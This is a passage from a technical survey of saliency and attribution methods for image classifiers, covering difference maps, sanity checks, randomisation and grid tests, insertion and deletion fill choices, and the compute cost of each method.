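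The defence also does not justify the normalised dual map in the worked example of failure. That map should explain why the network favours "zebra" over "not a zebra". The grass supplied 3 of the 8 points in favour of "zebra", so it is part of the explanation, but the rescaling removed it.

A contrast can also leave very little behind when two classes are nearly the same to the network. CASE checks for this by comparing the length of the remaining gradient with that of the original. None of 4,774 maps had a ratio below one in ten thousand. That threshold is very low, though. A remainder one thousandth as long as the original would have passed, and display software would have stretched it to full brightness.

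The defence works best when the user names a plausible rival, the method subtracts the scores without rescaling either side, and the map keeps its negative values. Visser and colleagues' concept scores meet these conditions, and their deletion tests support them. For beagle against foxhound, removing concepts changed the gap between the logits in the direction their signs predicted. Across 202 pairs of classes, the contrastive ranking beat an ordinary importance ranking most clearly for concepts that favoured the rival, which clipping at zero would have deleted.

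## Whether difference maps depend on the class and on the learned weights

A saliency map can look clean because it follows the picture rather than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, a class or any training data. A viewer who can see that the picture shows a bird may take a crisp outline of it as an explanation of the label "bird".

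The architecture alone can produce such outlines. Adebayo and colleagues take a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge their pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline appears even if the filter's values are random.

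CAM maps have a different architectural fault, which is that they can highlight parts of an image the network does not use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tested CAM-based methods on a version of VGG that does not use the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image. Every method except HiResCAM highlighted that strip to some extent. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, so a channel that matters in the upper part also highlights any part of the strip where it is active. Finer-CAM and DiffCAM calculate the weights differently but still use one per channel, so their maps can have the same fault.

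### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. In the first, the randomisation test, they replaced the learned weights with random values, both cumulatively from the output layer down and one layer at a time. The cumulative version had 17 stages for an Inception network trained on ImageNet. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could do no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains the link between images and labels should differ from the original network's map.

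The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Results were mixed for Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The signs in their maps changed almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for several more stages. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure used to compare the maps. On SSIM, which measures structural similarity between pictures, its Inception maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

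These experiments did not include difference maps. The signed gradient of a score difference is one gradient minus another, so it should pass wherever the plain gradient does. Li and colleagues include a sanity check of DiffCAM, but because the method doesn't use the output layer, only changes to the convolutional layers can test it. Even if those layers are random, their features may differ between a zebra and a group of horses, if only because of contrast and texture, so the map could still mark the zebra.

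### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

In *A Note About*, a reply to an early version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that two choices in the analysis had made Integrated Gradients look insensitive to the weights: taking absolute values and including black pixels. Taking absolute values treats evidence for and against a digit as the same. With a black reference, a black pixel always scores zero, whatever the network has learned, and nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their entries have a correlation above 0.8.

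They repeated the comparison on 50 digits. When they took absolute values and used only the nonzero pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. The remaining 0.4 also comes from the input rather than from learning, because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's own value. Two maps made from the same digit and unrelated random gradients had an average correlation of 0.424.

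Both sides agree that the signs change, but they disagree about whether to judge the map with or without its signs. People often look at maps without them. The same choice arises for difference maps, where removing the signs gives evidence for the rival class the same colour as evidence for the target.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made a different objection. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and a random network may highlight it too because nothing else is there. Similar maps from trained and random networks would then reflect the task rather than a fault in the attribution method. Writing $f_t$ for a network trained on task $t$ and $f_0$ for a random one, they define the effect of training on the map as

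$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(A(f_t,x) - A(f_0,x)\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

For Guided Backpropagation on ordinary digits, the difference in brackets is close to zero. When Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, the difference was clearly not zero. They also joined pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with an accuracy of about 0.77. In their examples, this network's maps marked only the relevant photograph, while the random network's maps marked both.

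These results, based on example pictures, show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to learned weights. Each comparison was between networks, not between two labels in the same network, so the results don't show whether the method responds to the class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Why some backward rules redraw the image

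Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation with a small random network. It has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU and an output layer. Consider a patch $y$ of the image and a filter $w$ whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The ReLU is on only if $w\cdot y > 0$, and the average contribution of such filters is

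$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

On average, the filters that respond to a patch add up to a faint copy of it. The plain gradient multiplies each filter by an output weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the filters' contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals, so the remaining contributions add up and the map reproduces the input image for any class.

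The filters must be small to reproduce the image with a realistic number of them. In the experiments, 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels reproduced a photograph of a cat better than 70,000 units that were each connected to every pixel of a smaller version. Deconv produced noise in the simplest network, but also reproduced the image once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling.

Training makes the reconstruction partial. Learned filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers filter out more. Randomising the convolutional layers of a trained VGG16 changed the guided map, but randomising the fully connected layers hardly changed it. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's results, because a network that has learned to ignore the baboon may filter out its patches before they reach the output layer. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph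 of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the plain gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation and Deconv maps hardly changed.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the explanation to Rectified Gradient and the positive-weights rule. During the backward pass, all these methods delete terms that would point away from the layer's activations. The remaining signal resembles the activations, and passing it down makes the signal in the next layer resemble that layer's activations more closely. At the input, the activations are the image itself, so the map can still resemble the image when the upper layers are randomised.

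Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG16 by measuring the cosine similarity between map and image. The similarity rose as they applied the modified rules to more layers, and was higher with random weights than with trained ones. The theory also requires the random weights to be equally likely to point in any direction. As predicted, weights drawn evenly from a ring worked about as well as normally distributed ones, and weights drawn evenly from a square worked much worse.

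According to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, the positive-weights rule removes the differences between classes because, with enough layers, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, varying only in strength. Zheng and colleagues object that maps would then be insensitive to any change in the top layers. When they set most of the weights there to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, the maps lost much of their content. The objection is not decisive, because a product of matrices that are mostly zeros need not approach rank one.

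### What subtraction can recover

If the maps for two classes contain the same redrawn image, subtracting one map from the other should remove that image. The rank-one account shows how this would work in contrastive Excitation Backprop, where each layer spreads a total of 1 over the units below. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 0.6 of its share to the unit directly below and 0.4 to the other. The class map starts entirely on the left unit and the dual map entirely on the right.

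| Layers passed | Class map | Dual map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.008, −0.008 |

After three layers, a viewer could not tell the two maps apart. Their difference is only 0.008, but when display software stretches it to full brightness, it looks the same as it did after one layer. Subtraction can therefore recover class information that is still in the maps' values but no longer visible. This may be why subtraction improved Deconv's pointing accuracy so much.

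The difference should also be more sensitive to learned output weights than either map alone, because those weights determine where the two maps start. But after the common pattern cancels, the pattern that fades most slowly can dominate what is left, which limits this sensitivity. In the two-unit example, every difference is a multiple of $(1, -1)$, so clipping leaves only two possible pictures. The zebra and elephant maps of Gu, Yang and Tresp kept more information than that.

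### The calculation can change while the map does not

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies the randomisation test to the backward pass as well as to the finished map. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the output to the pixels. The plain gradient and a large family of relevance-propagation rules each correspond to a probability distribution over these routes. The Hellinger distance between two such distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no route in common.

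When the experimenters randomised layers from the output down, the distance between routes jumped at the first layer and then levelled off near the value for two completely random networks. The maps kept more of their structure. After every layer of a vision transformer was randomised, one relevance-propagation map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, and another on VGG16 had 0.341. The size of the change in an image's routes was almost unrelated to the size of the change in its map, with correlations of at most 0.19.

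The backward calculation depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the contributions of all the routes are added up at each pixel. Users see only the resulting map, so the dependence that was lost in the sum is of no use to them. Subtracting two finished maps doesn't help if the information is already lost. A method that takes the difference before the backward pass, as contrastive Excitation Backprop does, is more likely to keep it.

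### Maps for two labels on one image

A map may depend on the learned weights and still ignore the class. *CASE* (2025) tests for this by making a map for each of the network's top two predicted classes on the same image and measuring how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. The test used 1,000 random ImageNet validation images per network, excluding those the network misclassified.

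| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Layer-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

DenseNet's results depended on the layer. In its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, Grad-CAM passed. In a later normalisation layer, where nearly all the channels were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

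The study's method, also called CASE, is a version of Grad-CAM that removes the part of the target's gradient lying along the rivals' average gradient. The rivals are the classes, typically three, that the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set. They are the same for every image, so they may not include the class that the network ranked second for a particular image.

The overlap test is easy for difference-based methods to pass. With a signed linear method, the maps of zebra minus horse and horse minus zebra are negatives of each other, so they cannot share any pixels after clipping, even if all the network's weights are random. Maps of pure noise would also pass if each class had its own noise. The 50% limit on overlap is also lenient, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would have only about 5% of their selected pixels in common. However, the maps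 for two similar birds may rightly overlap if the network recognises both by the head.

The same study tested whether the marked pixels mattered by removing the highest-ranked ones and measuring how far the network's confidence fell, with a larger fall indicating a better map.

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.2052 | 0.1919 | 0.2059 (Score-CAM) |
| DenseNet | 0.1163 | 0.1131 | 0.1248 (Layer-CAM, Score-CAM) |
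| ResNet | 0.1411 | 0.1360 | 0.1405 (Layer-CAM) |
| VGG | 0.1317 | 0.1328 | 0.1539 (Layer-CAM) |

CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network, and it was significantly worse than Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on VGG. It made the maps for two labels more distinct without finding pixels that mattered more to the prediction.

In a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on bird photographs annotated with how the species differ, and report that the regions their maps highlighted were consistent with those differences. There is no reason to expect such a match from a random network.

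### How much of a map is luck

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can also produce different maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 networks from different random starting weights. For each image, they divided the strength of the average map by the spread of the individual maps around it. A ratio below 1 means the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common. The table gives results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

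| Map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. Averaging the maps of 30 networks multiplies the ratio by about 5.5, and averaging 50 multiplies it by about 7. Both the starting weights and the random order of the training images affect the ratio. When all the networks began from the same weights, the ratio for ResNet18 rose only from 0.694 to 0.830.

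Woerl and colleagues want to learn what in the data predicts a label, so for them the variation between networks is noise. But different networks can rely on different features, so the variation may reflect a real difference that matters to someone checking one particular network. The average map would then describe a typical network and not the one being checked.

Subtracting the map of a second, independently trained network cancels the signal the two networks share and increases the spread by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With a signal-to-spread ratio of 0.589, the remaining noise would be about 2.4 times as strong as the shared signal that the subtraction removed.

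### Subtracting the map of a random-weight network

A random-weight network might be a good modified variant because it has the same architecture as the original but has learned nothing. The difference between the two maps should therefore show what training added. This difference is the bracketed term in Yona and Greenfeld's formula, but they used it to measure the effect of training, not to explain a prediction. None of the studies above tests whether such a map is a better explanation.

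Whether it could work depends on what random networks have in common. Write the map of a network with random weights $\theta_0$ as

$$A(f_{\theta_0},x) = m(x) + e_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the average over all random networks and $e_{\theta_0}(x)$ is particular to this one. Only $m(x)$ is a candidate for the architecture's share. For the signed gradient it is zero, because every set of random output weights is as likely as the same set with its signs reversed. Subtracting a random network's gradient map would therefore only add noise.

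Gradient times input maps from random networks all have the input as a factor, and subtraction does not remove it. If $g$ and $g_0$ are the gradients of the trained and random networks at a pixel of value $x$, the difference is $x\,(g - g_0)$. Black pixels have $x = 0$, so they still score zero and the outline of the digit remains.

Guided Backpropagation is the best case for subtraction because $m(x)$ is roughly the image itself, but the result still depends on how the maps are scaled. Suppose the random network's map is 1 on both the edge of an object and a lawn, while the trained network's map is 1 on the edge and 0 on the lawn. Subtracting the random map from the trained one gives 0 on the edge and −1 on the lawn, so clipping negative values leaves a blank map. If each map is first scaled to sum to 1, the differences are 0.5 and −0.5, and the edge remains after clipping. The untrained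 network's output scale is arbitrary, so it gives no reason to prefer either version.

A single random network is also a poor sample of its architecture. *Playing the Network Backward* found that two fully random networks shared almost none of the routes that reached the input, with a distance close to 1. Some of their maps may still look alike, since different routes can redraw the same image, but this isn't guaranteed for a given method. Averaging over many random networks would give a better estimate of $m(x)$. Subtracting feature maps channel by channel would still fail, because channels with the same index in different random networks are unrelated.

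The network's own starting weights might be a better choice than fresh random ones, since the channels at least begin in the same places. Woerl and colleagues found that trained networks produce more similar maps when they share starting weights. This suggests that the starting weights still have some effect on the maps after training, but not that subtracting the untrained map would remove it.

It isn't clear that the architecture's contribution to a map should be removed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained networks produce useful representations, and that randomly initialized networks fitted to a single image can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. A convolutional network may respond to edges partly because of its architecture, but its output still depends on them.

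## Whether difference maps do better than gradient maps in tests

Whether a difference map beats a gradient map depends on what the test measures. Some tests measure whether a map points at the right object, some whether it covers the whole object, and some whether it finds the pixels that the output depends on. Subtraction affects performance on these tests differently. A photograph of a zebra beside a horse can illustrate this, if we assume that three regions contribute fixed amounts to two logits.

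| | Zebra's flank | Zebra's legs | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Horse logit | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Zebra minus horse | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The zebra map peaks on the horse, whose shape also supports "zebra", so it fails the pointing game. After subtraction, the map peaks on the zebra's flank. But the zebra's legs disappear from the map because they support both classes equally, so it covers less of the animal. In the 2016 tests of contrastive Excitation Backprop, subtraction likewise improved pointing accuracy but produced less accurate bounding boxes.

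Whether the ordinary map or the difference map better finds the pixels that matter depends on which output the test measures. Blanking out the legs lowers the zebra logit from 15 to 11 but leaves the gap between the logits at zero, so the ordinary map is right about the logit and the difference map about the gap.

### Pointing at an object and covering it

A map can fail the pointing game because it is imprecise or because it marks another class's object. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) proposes a restricted version of the game to distinguish these causes. The restricted version uses only the map for the network's top class and scores it against every labelled class in the picture. If the score is about as high as in the ordinary game, the maps for different classes were probably all marking the same object. A difference-based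 method should show a large gap between the two scores.

Some comparisons leave out the base method, so they cannot show what subtraction adds. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) includes contrastive variants in its pointing game but excludes plain relevance propagation because that method ignores the class.

The game is also easy when one large object fills the picture. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where the box around the object covers 59% of the image on average. A random point scored 0.61, and Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. They also measured the share of each map's total strength that fell inside the object's exact outline, which encloses 18% of the image on average. Grad-CAM's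 share on Swin-B was only 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which involves no subtraction and measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Scoring rules can also put difference maps at a disadvantage. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before scoring it. In the zebra example, this would turn the horse's −3 into a peak as high as the flank's. An unclipped difference map would therefore score lower for correctly showing that the horse counts against "zebra".

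A map's resolution also affects its score. A common implementation of the pointing game counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value falls on the object, and in maps made of large patches, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. When *Playing the Network Backward* averaged every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells, the leading methods' scores moved closer together.

### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

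Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test with a partly known answer. They began with the grid pointing game, in which four photographs of different classes form a 2-by-2 grid. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$, the score for the photograph $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

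A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. But if two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of both dogs to identify either breed, and a map that marks both would be correct but score below 1.

Their stricter version, DiFull, removes this doubt by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each cell its own output layer, so no cell can affect another's score. The top-left and bottom-right cells show the same class, so the test shows whether a method marks everything that looks like the class or only the cell that determined the score. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method in each setting, with VGG11 and ResNet18.

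Two of the tested methods subtract one score from another. Ablation-CAM switches off a channel and measures the drop in the score, and Occlusion does the same with a covered patch of the image. The test included no methods based on dual units, contrasts between classes or reference groups. On DiFull, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM both marked the two copies of the repeated class, even though only one copy could affect the score. They did so because they give each channel a single weight for the whole grid, so subtracting scores neither caused nor prevented Ablation-CAM's error. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on DiFull because the gradient on a disconnected cell is zero, and Occlusion did well because covering such a cell cannot change the score.

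On the ordinary grid, gradient-based maps of the pixels were hardly better than chance. At the last convolutional layer, however, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, with grids 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM once Rao and colleagues had smoothed the maps with a filter 257 pixels wide. On ResNet18, smoothing helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers that scrambles the signs of the contributions.

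These results affect claims about difference maps because many such maps come from the last convolutional layer. When DiffCAM beats pixel-level Integrated Gradients on chest X-rays, part of the gain may come from the choice of layer. Its narrower lead over Grad-CAM better measures what the reference group adds. Finer-CAM's comparison with Grad-CAM does not have this problem, since both use the same layer.

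DiFull could test maps of the difference between two class logits, but the cells a correct map should mark would depend on where the logits come from. If both come from the top-left cell's output layer, the other cells cannot affect the difference. If the rival class's logit comes from another cell, that cell does affect the difference, and a correct map must mark it.

### Letting classes compete for each pixel

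Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, did use the grid to test a comparison between classes. Their framework, VAR, starts with an ordinary map $H_k$ for each class $k$ in a chosen set $K$. At every pixel it applies a softmax across the classes:

$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/t}}{\sum_{k\in K} e^{H_k(i,j)/t}}$$

The final map equals $H_c M_c$ where $M_c$ exceeds $1/|K|$ by more than $\tau$, and is zero elsewhere. $M_c$ equals $1/|K|$ when all the classes tie. Walter and colleagues set $t = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$. Gupta and Arora (2019) had proposed a similar competition in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Their method makes a map for every label and removes the less relevant pixels.

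VAR and subtraction keep different amounts of the original map. With two classes, zebra and horse, three pixels might come out as follows.

| Zebra map | Horse map | Subtraction | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A distinctive pixel keeps almost all of its strength, but a patch of lawn whose attribution is only one hundredth higher for the zebra also keeps about half of its strength. Subtraction would make that patch almost invisible.

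Adding classes changes the result. If $K$ also contains "sofa", and the sofa map is 0 at the first pixel, zebra and horse each get a softmax value of about 0.5, well above one third, so the pixel reappears in both maps with a value of 0.40. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage over subtraction because it preserves features that related classes share. It also preserves shared background, such as a lawn.

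VAR was tested on 12,500 grids and in an insertion test on blurred photographs. The table gives the insertion score and the share of saliency in the correct grid cell, before and after adding VAR. Higher is better for both.

| Base map | Grid, ResNet-50 | Grid, vision transformer | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
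| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

VAR improved every grid score, often by a lot. However, Walter and colleagues used the grid's own four classes as $K$, so the method was given the classes of the objects in the picture. On COCO photographs, where $K$ was again the labelled classes, the gains on ResNet-50 were much smaller, and Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.15 to 0.18. The maps also covered less of the target with VAR, with Grad-CAM's coverage falling from 98% to 86% on the grids and from 100% to 76% on COCO.

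The insertion scores barely changed on ResNet-50, and none improved on the transformer. Walter and colleagues suggest that insertion scores are higher when a map marks the whole object, whereas VAR marks a part of it, such as the handle of a cup. That explanation is reasonable, but this test still provides little evidence that VAR finds pixels that matter more.

They also ran the randomisation test on 10,000 images with ResNet-50. With VAR, all five kinds of map became less like the originals as more layers were randomised, and the improvement was largest for Guided Backpropagation and gradient times input. Some of this improvement is expected, because Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, so the winning class at each pixel depends on small differences that change as soon as the output weights do. The experiments compared VAR with the five base maps but not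 with subtraction, so they do not show whether the softmax is better than a simple difference.

### Networks whose workings are known

Even a grid does not show which pixels within a cell the network used. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, therefore set a network's weights by hand. They showed that designing the data is not enough, because a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the picture and ignoring equally informative ones in the centre. Their main network has 17 layers and identifies the most common colour among the patches in an image. Each logit is the number of pixels of one colour, so each of those pixels supports its own class and, after softmax, counts against the others.

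Zhang, Li and colleagues compared each map with the correct answer using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and counted 0.5 or higher as a pass. The methods that compare the image with a reference included Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was pure black. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, so it passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test scored positive or negative evidence separately. Grad-CAM passed on positive evidence, the only kind it shows.

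The main tests did not include dual units or class contrasts. This network would be a poor test of whether these methods remove shared background, because its background colour adds nothing to any logit.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, test the missing case on a small hand-built network for tabular data. Some of its inputs add the same amount to every logit, and the test penalises a method for giving those inputs credit. DeepLIFT had an error of 0.991 when applied to the logits. Subtracting the average contribution across classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, reduced the error to 0.000. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also had errors of 0.000 when applied to the probabilities instead of the logits.

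The result confirms the algebra and gives no reason to prefer subtraction over a map of the probability. A practical problem is that Captum, a widely used software library, applies DeepLIFT's normalisation to probabilities instead of logits. With its default settings, the error was 62.9.

Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, ordinary gradient times input put 96% of its saliency on the shape in a convolutional network. When shapes tended to appear on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to 50%, because the network had learned to use the background. A test that measures how much saliency falls on the object would score the maps lower in the second case, although they correctly reflected the network's use of the background.

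### How the fill value can decide the winner

Insertion and deletion tests seem to measure dependence directly, but they must put something in place of the missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that this fill value can decide which method wins, even for a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the test replaces a set $U$ of pixels with zeros, the score becomes

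$$f(x) - \sum_{i\in U} w_i x_i$$

The score falls fastest if the test removes the pixels with the largest $w_i x_i$ first. This is the order given by gradient times input and, for a linear model with a zero reference, by Integrated Gradients. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the expected score is

$$f(x) + \tfrac12\sum_{i\in U} w_i$$

The pixel's own value has dropped out, so only the weights matter, and those are what the plain gradient shows. (The published proof has a sign error. Noise of this kind raises each pixel on average, so the lowest score comes from taking the smallest weights first, not the largest. Noise that darkens pixels would give the published order.)

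In the investment example from the first section, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with holdings of 1,000 and 10. Setting the first holding to zero lowers $C$ by 1,050, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 100. Reducing each holding by 1 lowers $C$ by 1.05 and 10, respectively. Gradient times input therefore ranks the investments correctly when the test sets holdings to zero, and the gradient ranks them correctly when the test reduces each by 1.

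The same reasoning applies to the score used in a test. In the zebra and horse example, a deletion test can measure either the zebra logit or the gap between the two logits. The table shows the sum of the scores left after each of the three removals, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Zebra logit | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map: horse, flank, legs | 9 + 4 + 0 = 13 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
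| Difference map: flank, legs, horse | 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 | −3 − 3 + 0 = −6 |

If contributions are additive, deleting inputs in the order given by a score's own map lowers that score as fast as possible. The ordinary map therefore does at least as well as a difference map when the test tracks one logit, and the difference map does at least as well when the test tracks the gap between two logits.

This fits the results for Finer-CAM and for Wang and Wang's contrast, which did best on tests that compare classes or track probability. The result for contrastive relevance propagation is more surprising, because it beat plain relevance on AlexNet in a test that tracked only the correct class's activation. This suggests that the plain relevance map had a flaw that subtraction partly corrected.

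Real networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with different fills. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill to another. The insertion rankings were steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network processed as very unlike its training data. Maps therefore scored well mostly by making the image look normal again quickly. UNI's best results were on insertion, so they may partly reflect this effect.

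*AttributionLab* directly checks these tests against a known right answer. When the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, the correlation between a test's ranking of methods and the true ranking was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion.

More realistic fills can hide a feature's importance. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator replaces the deleted snow with new snow, the classifier's score hardly falls, and the snow wrongly appears unimportant. The test would therefore not penalise a difference map that had cancelled out the snow.

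A method can get a high score on these tests by optimising the score directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that try many masked versions of an image and keep the regions that best preserve the prediction. Such searches now get the highest scores on the insertion and deletion tests. With 64 regions, a search that tries every remaining region at each step needs 2,080 forward passes.

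### Vision transformers

Few studies directly compare difference maps with gradient maps on vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids, but none of the methods took a difference between classes or networks. *DAVE* (2026) compares its new attribution method for vision transformers with six others, none of which contrasts classes. The remaining evidence is VAR's mixed results and example pictures from Eriksson and colleagues, who applied Wang and Wang's contrast to attention maps.

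Results from convolutional networks may not hold for other architectures. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing accuracy on each network, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score of a random point. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less compute and lets every location draw on the whole image, and its final features were spread much more evenly than Swin's. A contrast between class scores changes how Grad-CAM weights those features, but it cannot restore location information they have lost.

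For text transformers, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tested the choice of reference more directly than most image studies have. It subtracts the activations of reference texts. References from other classes gave the most faithful maps, followed by random references and then references from the same class. The gain therefore came from the contrast between classes, not just from subtracting a reference.

### What the methods cost

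The table shows how many passes through the network each method needs to make one map. Backward passes carry the gradient or relevance from the output towards the pixels.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access to the network | Extra data | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | Gradients | None | Logit or probability |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | Gradients and activations at one layer | None | Layer |
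| Integrated Gradients | Often 15 to 50 | Often 15 to 50 | Gradients | A reference input | Reference, number of steps |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 1 | 1 | Weights and activations, layer by layer | None | Layer |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | 1 | 2 | Weights and activations, layer by layer | None | Dual, propagation rule |
| Difference between class scores, including Finer-CAM | 1 | 1 | Same as the base map | None | Rivals and their weights |
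| Ablation-CAM | 1 plus 1 per channel | 0 | Activations that the user can switch off | None | Layer |
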